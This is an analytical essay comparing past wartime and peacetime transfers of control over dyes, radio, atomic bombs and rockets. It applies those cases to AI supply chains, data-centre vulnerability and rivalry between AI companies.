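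In one respect, the war helped those competitors. Napoleon's ban on British goods, which began in 1806, sheltered textile makers on the Continent. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018), Réka Juhász found that the parts of the French Empire that lost most of their trade with Britain expanded mechanised spinning more than the parts that could still trade. The difference lasted for decades. Skilled people also moved from Britain to enemy territory, although British law forbade craftsmen to emigrate. From 1799, the English mechanic William Cockerill was building wool-spinning machines at Verviers, in what is now Belgium and was then part of France.

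*‘Clause and effect’*, a study from Queen's University Belfast, examines a new clause in British patents between 1793 and 1820 that compelled inventors to supply the military. The clause gave the government a claim on what inventors made, but they kept their patents.

Britain kept its industrial lead through its wars with France. By Paul Bairoch's estimates, its share of world manufacturing rose from 4.3% in 1800 to 9.5% in 1830, while France's rose only from 4.2% to 5.2%. Britain was still well ahead in the 1840s. It would very probably have led without the wars too, because the main inventions came before them. The wars may have widened the gap by hurting France or narrowed it by slowing British investment, and the evidence does not show which effect was larger.

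### How Germany lost its monopoly in dyes

A country can also lose its lead in a technology in peacetime, as Britain did with synthetic dyes. An English chemist, William Perkin, made the first commercially successful one in 1856, but German companies had about half of the world industry by 1870 and about 85% by 1900, according to ICIS's *Germany beat the British to dominate dyes* (2008). Much of the German advantage came from university-trained chemists and organised research, rather than from cheap raw materials or a large home market, since British and American firms had more of both.

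The First World War affected trade first. Moser and Voena (2012) report in *Compulsory Licensing* that the United States imported 90% of its indigo from Germany in 1914. The last shipment of German dyes to get past the British blockade arrived in March 1915, and the price of indigo rose from 20 cents a pound in 1914 to nearly 70 cents in 1917.

American law then changed who could use German inventions. The Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917 let American firms use enemy-owned patents for the war effort, and a week before the armistice Congress extended the act to confiscate all such patents. The Chemical Foundation, acting for the government, licensed them to American firms at below-market rates, mostly between 1919 and 1922.

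Moser and Voena used these licences to measure how much access to foreign patents helps a country's own inventors. They sorted 128,953 American chemical patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 narrow subclasses of technology. American firms had taken licences in 336 of them. The study compares the rise in patenting by Americans in those 336 subclasses with the rise elsewhere:

$$P_{ct}=\alpha+\beta\,(L_c\times A_t)+\gamma Z_{ct}+\delta_t+f_c+\varepsilon_{ct}$$

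Here $P_{ct}$ is the number of patents Americans received in subclass $c$ in year $t$, and $Z_{ct}$ is the number foreigners received. $L_c$ is 1 if the subclass had at least one licence and 0 otherwise, and $A_t$ is 1 in every year after 1918, so $\beta$ measures the extra patenting associated with a licence. The term $\delta_t$ controls for whatever affected the whole industry in a given year, such as tariffs, and $f_c$ controls for permanent differences between subclasses. The remaining terms are a constant and random error.

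The estimate of $\beta$ was 0.151 patents per subclass per year, about 24% of the average of 0.619. After further tests, Moser and Voena put the increase at about 20%. They also found that French inventors, who could not take out licences, had not begun to patent more in the same subclasses, so the temporary absence of German competitors cannot easily explain the American rise.

American firms chose which patents to license, which could have biased the result. But they tended to choose fields in which they were weak. Before the war, Americans had produced 85% of the inventions in all the subclasses where enemy patents were available, but only 50% in those where firms took licences. Moser and Voena conclude that their estimate is, if anything, too low. When they counted each patent only in its primary subclass, however, the increase fell to 8% and was no longer statistically significant, although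 each additional licence was still associated with more patents.

The effect was also small compared with the whole industry. An extra 0.151 patents a year in each of 336 subclasses adds up to about 51 a year, or roughly 1% of American patenting in all the subclasses studied. This total excludes any benefit to neighbouring subclasses, which the method cannot detect.

### Why the patents took so long to pay off

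The increase in patents first became statistically significant among those granted in 1927 and was strongest from 1931 onwards. Since the Patent Office typically took two or three years to grant an application, the full benefit began six to nine years after most of the licensing.

Moser and Voena attribute the delay to the time American firms needed to learn the German technology. The Winthrop Chemical Company had acquired Bayer's machinery as well as its patents, but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell, because the German supervisors were in jail or had been deported. Du Pont's first batches of indigo came out green. BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia described the temperatures and pressures in detail but not how to prepare the catalysts, and American firms needed nearly a decade to reproduce the process.

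Schröter (1988), in *Cartels as a Form of Concentration in Industry*, notes that between the wars, companies with a licence for another company's dye still often could not match its quality without technical help. Very few could manage without such help, and the German giant IG Farben could do so most easily.

Making a product seems to have taught firms much more than watching others make it. Each licence Du Pont took was associated with about four times as many extra Du Pont patents as each licence another American firm took. However, Du Pont may have chosen licences in fields where it already had plans, so the comparison does not prove that the licences caused the difference.

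### How far German chemistry recovered

German firms returned quickly after the war. In the chemical classes that Moser and Voena studied, German inventors received 259 American patents in 1911, 32 in 1919 and 353 in 1930. In the licensed subclasses, they received 103 in 1911, 2 in 1919 and 103 in 1930. But their share of all patents in those subclasses fell from 67% in 1911 to 37% in 1930, because the number granted to everyone else more than tripled. Some fall was likely even without licensing, since the licensed subclasses were necessarily ones where Germans had been active.

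Losing their American patents to compulsory licensing did not seem to discourage German inventors. Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, examined 79,591 chemical patents issued in Germany. After 1918, Germans applied for 28% more patents in the affected fields, relative to other fields of chemistry. Baten and colleagues suggest that new competition pushed German firms to invent more. Some of the extra patents were probably strategic and of low value, but the rise was still 17% among patents that owners thought worth renewing for at least five years. Patenting in these fields may already have been rising slightly faster before 1918, so the licences may not explain the whole increase.

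The German industry also reorganised. According to *1931*, part of BASF's company history, six firms merged into IG Farben to regain the competitiveness they had lost after the war. Within a few years of the merger in 1925, IG Farben was dividing world markets with Swiss, French and British producers in a cartel. Schröter found that nearly all the dyes the French brought into the cartel depended on licences from IG Farben, while the Swiss had their own dyes. The Swiss had profited from the war as neutrals. Turnover at the Swiss firm Sandoz grew from 6 million francs in 1914 to 52 million in 1920, though inflation accounts for some of that.

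About ten years after the First World War, Germany still led in dyes but no longer had a near-monopoly. Thirty years after it, the United States was clearly ahead in chemicals, but by then Germany had lost another war and the Allies were breaking up IG Farben. The German industry survived both. Time's *Germany the big mix* (1968) reports annual sales of $1.8 billion at Bayer, one of IG Farben's three main successors.

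Without the First World War, Germany's 85% share would probably have fallen more slowly. The United States had the raw materials and customers to build its own industry, and a tariff could have protected it. The war brought protection and access to German patents within a few years, but it could not supply the chemists the industry needed.

### How American Marconi became RCA

The First World War also moved control of American radio from a British company to an American one, although Britain and the United States had fought on the same side.

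Before World War I, the best radio systems came from the British company Marconi and the German company Telefunken, according to FoundSF's *Navy Contracts and Expansion at Federal During World War I*. Marconi's subsidiary, American Marconi, was the dominant operator in the United States. The US Navy preferred to buy from American companies, but their equipment was often worse. During the war, the government took control of the country's radio stations, and manufacturers could ignore one another's patents when supplying the government.

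The most valuable transmitter at the end of the war was General Electric's (GE) Alexanderson alternator, which could send messages reliably across the Atlantic. According to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963), Marconi offered just over $3 million for 24 complete transmitters and wanted exclusive use of the technology. In April 1919 two naval officers, William Bullard and Stanford Hooper, persuaded GE to break off the negotiations, arguing that the sale would give Britain a monopoly in world communications.

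Bullard also privately told GE's Owen Young that President Wilson wanted American control of radio. The evidence for Wilson's involvement comes mostly from later recollections, because nobody investigated it until 1929, after he and Bullard had died.

GE had spent more than $1 million on a machine with no buyer. It decided to set up its own operating company and buy American Marconi for it. The navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, would not commit the government to supporting a private monopoly, so GE went ahead without a charter. The British directors were reluctant to sell but feared that Congress would ban foreign control of American stations. In September 1919 they sold GE their 364,826 shares in the subsidiary, and GE formed the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) the following month. RCA's directors had to be American citizens, and foreigners could vote no more than 20% of its stock.

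RCA took over American Marconi's skilled staff along with its stations and patents, so its equipment did not sit idle as Winthrop's machines had. According to Howeth, the employees noticed only a new name on their pay cheques. RCA still lacked some of the patents it needed for a complete system, but gained access to them through agreements with the telephone company AT&T in 1920 and with Westinghouse in 1921. In October 1921 it joined the main British, French and German companies in a South American consortium, whose American chairman could veto decisions that were unfair to a minority.

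Radio was under American control, but not the Navy's. RCA refused to sell vacuum tubes to competing operators, and by December 1920 Hooper was complaining that some of its managers were determined to have a monopoly. Broadcasting then grew quickly, and Americans bought 100,000 receivers in 1922 and 550,000 in 1923, many from companies that ignored RCA's patents. As civilian use outgrew military use, responsibility for radio policy shifted to the Department of Commerce and later to the Federal Communications Commission.

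The Navy permanently changed who owned American radio, but the technical advantage it had fought over was temporary. RCA was still the leading American radio company ten years after its founding, and after thirty years it was a leader in television. In 1922 the magazine Radio Broadcast boasted that America had more very powerful stations than the rest of the world combined. Within a few years, vacuum-tube transmitters and short-wave radio had made the alternator and such stations outdated, and from 1926 Marconi used short waves to build a strong new network for the British Empire.

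Without the Navy's intervention, Marconi would probably have obtained the alternator, since Young later recalled that only the royalties remained to be settled. The Navy may not have needed a war to intervene. In 1915, before the United States entered the war, the State Department refused to help American Marconi in South America because of its foreign ties. But the war left the stations under government control, and it showed Wilson what radio could do when his broadcast peace terms, the Fourteen Points, reached people across Europe.

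### Atomic bombs and rockets in the 1940s

No country had an atomic bomb when the Second World War began, so the war could not displace an existing leader in the technology. The underlying science was public, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann having discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. In March 1940 two refugees in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of the rare isotope uranium-235, and in July 1941 a British government committee concluded that such a bomb was feasible.

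Britain may have been ahead in understanding the bomb at that point, but it could hardly spare the factories to build one, and German bombers could have reached them. It was already giving the United States military secrets in return for help with manufacturing. In September 1940, a mission under Henry Tizard had brought the Americans the cavity magnetron, which made powerful compact radar possible. Britain shared the committee's findings in 1941, and dozens of British scientists later joined the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme.

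Wartime sharing of atomic knowledge was easier to start than to undo. In August 1943 Britain and the United States agreed at Quebec to work together on the bomb. In August 1946 President Truman signed a law that stopped Americans from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country, including Britain. The plants stayed in the United States, but the British scientists went home with what they had learned. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the team that built the bomb Britain tested in 1952.

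The Soviet Union got much of the same knowledge through spies. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team, gave it a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, copied that design. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway cites estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without such intelligence, which would mean that spying saved two or three years. Soviet scientists still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. They also used uranium they had found in defeated Germany, and German specialists helped them purify it.

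Germany led in large rockets until its defeat in 1945. Its V-2, which first flew successfully in October 1942, could carry about a tonne of explosive roughly 300 kilometres. In 1945 the Americans shipped home parts for about a hundred V-2s and soon brought over Wernher von Braun and more than a hundred of his colleagues. In October 1946 the Soviet Union moved more than 2,000 German specialists in rocketry and other fields, with their families, in a single operation.

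The United States kept von Braun's team together, and the team put the first American satellite into orbit in 1958 and designed the rocket that took people to the Moon in 1969. The Soviet government kept its German rocket engineers apart from its main design bureaus and sent them home in the 1950s. Meanwhile, Soviet engineers under Sergei Korolev went from copying the V-2 to launching the first satellite in 1957. German expertise mattered in both countries, but the Soviet case suggests that a country with good engineers of its own does not need foreign experts for long.

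American leaders decided against a preventive war while they still had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. The United States was still ahead in 1955, but by 1975 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Germany never regained its lead in rockets.

Without World War II, somebody would probably still have built an atomic bomb, because physicists everywhere knew about fission by 1939. But few governments would have spent about $2 billion on one in peacetime, and it is hard to guess which would have done so first. Many leading physicists had already left Germany and Italy before the war because of persecution. The war's effect on rocketry is easier to see, since Germany would have been very unlikely to give up its rocket engineers if it had not lost.

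### Changes in ownership and changes in skill

The table shows who led in each technology. The periods are counted from the end of each war, and the entries for dyes include related chemicals.

| Technology | Before the war | About ten years after | About thirty years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton and steam machinery | Britain | Britain | Britain |
| Synthetic dyes | Germany | Germany, with a smaller share | United States |
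| Long-distance radio | Britain | United States and Britain | United States |
| Atomic bombs | Nobody | United States | United States and Soviet Union |
| Large rockets | Germany | United States and Soviet Union | United States and Soviet Union |

Ownership here means the legal right to use a technology or physical possession of the plant. Skill means the ability to make the technology work and improve it. A government can transfer ownership with a single law, as the United States did with German patents, but it needs either people who already have the skill or years for its own people to learn it.

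The largest immediate gains came when a technology's assets and the people who could run them changed hands together. RCA could operate American Marconi's stations from its first day because the staff came with them. Du Pont had the right to make German dyes but only incomplete instructions, which came from a British firm that had bought a confiscated German plant. In the licensed fields, the main rise in American invention took most of a decade to arrive. Fuchs's information fell in between. Soviet scientists learned from it which design would work and avoided some mistakes, but they had to build the industry themselves.

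The old leader's chances of recovery also depended on whether it kept its skilled people. German chemical firms lost their American patents and subsidiaries but kept most of their chemists and their main factories, so they were competing again within a few years. Marconi kept its engineers in Britain and recovered with short-wave radio. Germany never recovered in rocketry, where it lost its leading engineers, its test sites and the army that had paid for them.

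Countries found it easier to end another country's monopoly on a new technology than to catch up with the leader. After 1918, several countries learned to make dyes they had once imported, and most never depended on Germany again, but Germany remained the strongest producer for years. The Soviet Union likewise ended the American monopoly on nuclear weapons long before its arsenal matched the American one.

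Most of the transfers took place after the fighting had stopped, through laws, contracts and recruitment. The winner's government usually decided who would get the technology, even when the previous owner was an ally. Physical destruction explains little of the change in control. Bombing and blockade mattered in the 1940s, but British Marconi lost its subsidiary without any damage to its stations, and the victors wanted German rocket works because so much in them was intact.

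### What the four cases cannot show

These episodes are famous largely because something dramatic happened in them. Many technologies went through the same wars without changing hands, and their histories don't focus on who controlled them. Four cases would be too few even if they had been drawn at random. If three of the four showed a lasting change, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 19% to 99%.

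Whether a case counts as a lasting change is also a matter of judgement. Dyes count if control means holding a monopoly, which Germany lost, but hardly count if it means being a leading producer, which Germany remained. The cases therefore cannot show what share of wars change control, which had to be assumed in the earlier estimates.

It is just as hard to know what would have happened without the wars. The United States gained in three of the four episodes, but it already had the world's largest economy in 1914 and might have taken the lead in chemicals and radio anyway. Moser and Voena could compare licensed with unlicensed technologies under the same government in the same years, but nobody can compare the Britain that fought Napoleon with one that stayed at peace. Even Moser and Voena's comparison shows only how the licences affected American patenting, not who would have led the chemical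 industry if Congress had left German patents alone.

Later events also make the longer comparisons harder to interpret. The thirty years after 1918 include Hitler's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Moser and Voena traced 62 of the dismissed chemists and found that 32 eventually reached the United States. This transfer of skill began in peacetime and was not caused by the First World War's patent seizures.

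Finally, none of these technologies could improve itself, which limits Kokotajlo's comparison between AI and the Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union had years to catch up because American scientists were still working at human speed. A follower that needed ten years to learn might never catch up with self-improving AI of the kind Sytsma simulated. But a system that could teach its new owners how to use it might also shorten the learning that delayed Du Pont, and no case from 1793 to 1949 shows which effect would be stronger.

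## Whether war could destroy or capture the means of making AI

Bombing did little to change who controlled dyes, radio or rockets, but AI depends on a few chip factories that nobody could quickly rebuild. Ferguson (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the AI race has no meaningful regulation, so only financial and physical limits constrain it. Damage to physical inputs such as chip factories could therefore hold back the leader in that race, even without a law or treaty to do so.

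Making AI requires chip factories and their equipment, data centres, electric power, skilled people, and model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. An attacker could use some of these itself, but for most, it could only prevent others from using them.

### Chip factories and the machines inside them

TSMC's factories in Taiwan make about 90% of the world's most advanced processor chips. AI chips also need fast memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, happens mostly in Taiwan. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits, and it sold about 50 a year from 2023 to 2025.

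Even slight damage can stop a chip factory. In March 2021 a fire at a Renesas plant in Japan damaged 23 machines, and the company needed about three months to restore full production, even in peacetime and with urgent help from suppliers. Building a new factory takes far longer. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in April 2021 and started volume production in late 2024, near the lower end of Sytsma's range of 2.5 to 6.5 years.

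An invader would struggle to run a captured chip factory. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that an invasion would make its plants inoperable, because they need constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. ASML can reportedly disable its most advanced chipmaking machines remotely.

### How long Taiwan's output would take to replace

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes estimates that other firms could catch up with TSMC in 20 months and that a worldwide slump would last 15 years.

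Twenty months is less than Sytsma's shortest time for building one factory, so that estimate is plausible only if rivals use factories that already exist or are nearly finished, or if catching up means matching TSMC's technology rather than its volume. Fifteen years is more than twice Sytsma's longest construction time, so a slump that long would have to involve other losses besides buildings, such as key suppliers, expertise or the money to invest.

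As another rough check, if a war destroyed 150 EUV machines and ASML kept making 50 a year, replacing them would take three years, even if no other customer received any. A recovery time of three to seven years therefore seems more likely than either estimate, provided that the war does not disrupt ASML or its suppliers.

New factories in the United States will reduce the loss, but slowly. In January 2026 TSMC planned to start production at its second Arizona plant in the second half of 2027. It expects Arizona eventually to have about 30% of its capacity for its most advanced chips. Intel began volume production in Arizona with its own most advanced process in October 2025. That month TSMC made the first Arizona wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor planned to open a packaging plant in Arizona in 2028. Until such plants open,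 the United States could lose access to finished AI chips even if its own chip factories kept running.

China's chip factories are less advanced but depend less on Taiwan. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so its largest chipmaker, SMIC, prints fine circuits with repeated passes on older machines, which costs more and spoils more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype had not yet produced working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

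### A war that destroys the factories, and one that bargains over them

A simple model separates the effect on total compute from the effect on the American lead. Suppose the United States starts with 50 units of compute and China with 10. This five-to-one ratio matches Epoch AI's 2025 finding that about 75% of the performance in its sample of large AI clusters was in the United States and 15% in China. The other numbers are invented.

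In a normal year, the United States adds 40 units of compute, including 4 from domestic factories. China adds 8, including 3 from domestic factories. Both countries depend on Taiwan for the rest. The table shows each country's compute after four years.

| What happens | United States | China | Total | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | 210 | 42 | 252 | 5.0 to 1 |
| Taiwan's output is lost for all four years | 66 | 22 | 88 | 3.0 to 1 |
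| American supply recovers after 20 months, but China stays cut off | 150 | 22 | 172 | 6.8 to 1 |
| The factories survive, and a settlement moves 10 units a year from the United States to China | 170 | 82 | 252 | 2.1 to 1 |

If the factories are destroyed and nobody replaces them, total compute ends up about 65% lower than it would have been without a war. The American lead also shrinks, because China's home production is larger relative to what it already has. If the two countries start with $A_0$ and $B_0$ units and add $a$ and $b$ a year at home, the ratio after $t$ years is

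$$R(t)=\frac{A_0+at}{B_0+bt}.$$

The ratio of American to Chinese chips moves steadily towards the ratio of the two countries' domestic production. To keep its lead of five to one, the United States would have to make at least five times as many chips at home as China does, allowing for differences in quality.

War could instead widen the American lead. The Taiwan post predicts that Washington would stop selling chips to China during a war and crack down on smuggling. In the third row, American supply recovers within 20 months and the ban stays in place. Everyone has less compute than they would without a war, but China loses a larger share.

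In the last row, nobody loses compute overall, but the American lead shrinks the most. China might get such a settlement without invading, by blockading Taiwan or seizing its outlying islands. Taiwan imports about 95% of its energy and in 2025 stored only about eleven days' supply of natural gas, so a blockade could stop the factories without damaging them. China could then offer to lift the blockade in return for chips or technology.

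Concessions in a settlement could also last longer than war damage. A country can rebuild a factory, but the United States could not take back TSMC's or ASML's methods once it had let China have them. If the settlement covered only finished chips, the United States could stop the supply again, though that might restart the conflict.

The post also describes a wider chip war, in which China disables American factories with cyberattacks and the United States retaliates against Chinese ones. If nobody could make new chips, the balance would depend on the existing stock, and the lead in the model would stay at five to one.

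The model leaves out wear and the growth of production. World compute has been growing so fast that new chips soon outnumber old ones, so the real balance would move towards the ratio of new production sooner than the table shows. Over a twenty-year transition, how fast each side rebuilt would matter more than how many chips it had when the war began.

### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

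Data centres are less concentrated than chip factories, but they are large, fixed targets. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Another drone damaged one in Bahrain when it landed nearby, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that the strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and that water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage.

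AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate groups of data centres that can back one another up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones at once, which standard recovery plans did not allow for. If each zone had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing at least two of the three would be about 0.03%. Separate zones therefore protect well against fires and ordinary power cuts, but an enemy can deliberately hit several on the same day.

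AWS immediately warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Further strikes followed in March and early April. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that AWS stopped billing customers for the UAE region while it made repairs. At the end of April, Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported 37 disrupted services in that region.

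AWS's whole Bahrain region went offline in April, when the fighting disrupted a second zone there. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. It promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027 but gave no date for reopening the region.

Most customers avoided permanent loss by moving to other regions. AWS had recommended this after the first strikes, and most had left Bahrain before the second zone failed, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The early outages still affected some banks.

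The strikes also led the UAE to reconsider one of the largest AI projects outside the United States, a 5-gigawatt campus planned for a single site of 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that six people familiar with the matter told Reuters the design was being reconsidered, and four of them said the UAE would now probably spread the data centres across the country. In April, Iran's armed forces had released a video that named the project as a potential target and claimed to show its location.

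NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* reports that officials were considering missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling for the hub. They might put the most sensitive facilities underground or inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was going ahead as planned. But Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* notes that OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of the capacity, had still not signed a lease more than a year after the project was announced. The delay may have causes besides the threat of attack.

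The strikes show that a regional power can put large data centres out of service for months. AWS had plenty of capacity elsewhere, so they are not evidence that such a power can change who leads in AI. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that most American and Chinese data centres will be on home territory, where only the most aggressive attacks could reach them. But if much of the economy came to depend on a few dozen huge campuses, each would be an attractive target.

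Rebuilding a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years by Sytsma's figures, assuming the owner can buy new chips. During a war over Taiwan, the owner might not be able to buy them, so the damage from the same drone strike could last far longer.

### Power and materials

An attacker can stop a data centre by cutting off its power. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) notes that every additional megawatt of computing needs substations, high-voltage lines and cooling systems. In 2025, American buyers typically waited more than two years for a large power transformer. Power supplies are more spread out than chip factories, but one data-centre campus may depend on only a few substations.

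Repairing equipment can be much quicker than replacing it. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. The utility rerouted electricity to avoid a major blackout and repaired the substation in 27 days. A campus that uses as much electricity as a city would be harder to supply from elsewhere, and an army could attack the repaired equipment again.

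China can also restrict the materials without using force. Its export controls on critical minerals have already delayed American data-centre projects and raised their costs, according to War on the Rocks. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns that China's growing role in assembling AI-driven machines could make other countries depend on it for more parts. An embargo would hurt China's own sales, but the United States would run the same risk if it cut off China's supply of chips.

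### Model weights and skilled people

An attacker can use stolen weights at once if it has enough compute. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a small portable drive. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in a little over two hours. The owner would still have the original, but its lead would narrow.

Destroying weights is much harder, because a developer can keep copies in several countries. AWS customers who lost their data in Bahrain had no such copies. But each extra copy gives thieves another place to steal the weights from. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes strictly separating the parts of a data centre and using one-way data links, and argues that operators could build such centres now with proven technology. These centres would protect weights better against spies than against missiles.

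Skilled people are harder to replace than model weights and harder to capture than buildings. Even abroad, TSMC relies on Taiwanese staff, who made up about half of its 2,200 employees in Arizona in 2024. If engineers could leave during a war, their new employers might gain more than an invader who captured the factory without them.

An enemy may also try to kill such people. The Taiwan post lists assassinations among the likely results if governments start treating AI as a national security matter during a war. In June 2025, Israel killed more than ten Iranian nuclear scientists. Killing a few researchers would do less harm to a company with thousands of them, especially if the researchers had already published or shared their methods.

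### What a strike on Chinese data centres could achieve

*Superpowers and AGI*, which Jacob Stokes wrote for CNAS, covers how a state that is behind could respond if its rival were close to AGI or already had it. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes his options. The state could sabotage the rival's systems through infiltrators or cyberattacks, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The final and "most dangerous" option is to attack with missiles and bombs.

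The quoted passage refers to "the leading state's AGI systems", so a Chinese government that had fallen behind could apply the same reasoning to American data centres. The report's summary also advises the United States to prepare to copy or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Theft would let the United States use the technology, whereas bombing would only deny it to China, perhaps only briefly.

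A successful strike might stop a training run and destroy chips that China could not easily replace under American export controls. But copies of the weights would probably survive, as would researchers who could start again elsewhere. FPRI reports that China's 2024 national computing plan includes more than 300 new data centres for both commercial and military use. An attacker would have to decide which ones mattered. Stokes also warns that AGI may not appear at a single, observable moment.

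China could also retaliate with nuclear weapons. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, calls talk of attacking civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism. It warns that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could be labelled a strategic threat. The commentary is an angry response to the proposal, but it doesn't show what Beijing would do after a strike.

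### Preparing to survive an attack

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is meant to make such attacks less worthwhile. It draws on the Cold War, when both sides stabilised their nuclear rivalry by putting missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. A state whose weapons could survive a first strike had less reason to launch in a hurry, and its enemy had less to gain by attacking.

A resilient AI industry would likewise give a rival less reason to attack. If the United States could also counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, it would have less reason to panic when that rival moved ahead. Frelinger and Mueller propose this to avoid disaster whatever path AI takes and to keep as many choices open as possible, not to win the race. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats resilience as a core part of competing in AI.

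An AI industry is harder to protect than nuclear forces. A submarine only has to survive long enough to retaliate, whereas an AI industry has to keep working for years, which requires electricity, spare parts and new chips.

Data centres benefit most from dispersal. An attacker able to destroy three sites could destroy all of a single 5-gigawatt campus, but only 30% of the same capacity if it were split equally among ten sites. But the owner would have to pay for ten sets of defences and power connections, and might find it harder to train one model across all the sites.

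Spreading out chip factories costs more and takes longer. Lisa Su, head of the chip designer AMD, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona plant cost 5% to 20% more than chips from Taiwan. If a buyer faces a 2% chance each year of losing three years' supply, its average loss is 6% of a year's supply per year. Paying 10% more to remove that risk looks like a bad deal if the chips are worth only what they cost. A government that expects chips to determine who controls AI would value them far more, and might have to pay the difference. The new factories would still all depend on ASML.

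A two-year transition would end before anyone could finish a chip factory begun at its start, while a twenty-year one leaves time for three rounds of construction, even at Sytsma's slowest pace. But spreading out chip factories could also tempt a rival to attack before the work is finished, while it can still do serious damage. Metaculus forecasts put the yearly risk of an invasion of Taiwan highest before 2028, when TSMC's second Arizona plant will at best have just opened. The new factories would therefore help much more in a war in the 2030s than in one that began before 2028.

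## How rivalry between companies, and between companies and governments, moves control

Control of AI can also change hands while every chip factory and data centre keeps running. A long transition gives companies more time to overtake or buy one another, employees more time to leave and start competitors, and governments more time to impose new terms.

Suppose the company with the most control over AI has a constant chance $c$ each year of losing that position. The chance that today's leading company keeps it throughout a transition of $T$ years is then $(1-c)^T$. If $c$ is 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, that chance is 81% over two years, 35% over ten and 12% over twenty.

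The relative positions of AI companies can change a lot in a few years. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and by the summer of 2026 its revenue may have overtaken OpenAI's.

### How often the best model changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of overall capability for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen other models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

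However, companies often overtook their own models. By a rough count from the release dates, only about eight of the 17 changes, or three or four a year, moved the lead to a different company, and it alternated between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Epoch counts any increase in the score, so some of the changes are too small to mean much. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. In another edition of Epoch's data, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 161.3 to 161.0. Both scores have a margin of error of several points.

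So far, rivalry between companies has moved the lead in AI only from one American company to another. According to Epoch AI, American companies have developed every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months.

### Revenue, mergers and access to customers

Revenue is a better guide than test scores to which company customers choose. In mid-August 2026, The Business Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, which scales recent sales to a full year, had passed $40 billion. A few days later, Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's had topped $65 billion by the end of July. On 29 September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's figure near $70 billion.

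The two OpenAI figures may not measure the same thing, since a rise of about 75% in seven weeks would be extraordinary. If the reports are taken at face value, Anthropic was well ahead in the summer and OpenAI caught up within two months.

Mergers can change who controls access to AI without changing which model is best. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed its $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. Nvidia promised to leave the site open. Nvidia already designs many of the chips AI developers rely on, and the purchase also gives it influence over how they distribute their models.

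SpaceX, which also makes the Grok models, bought the coding tool Cursor. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI models and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. The purchase gave SpaceX a direct route to programmers, but it did not guarantee that they could keep using OpenAI's models through Cursor.

### How IBM lost control of the personal computer

A company can lead a market and still lose control of it to its suppliers. IBM developed its first personal computer in about a year by buying most of the parts from other companies. The machine went on sale in August 1981 with an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system. Microsoft kept the right to sell the operating system to other manufacturers.

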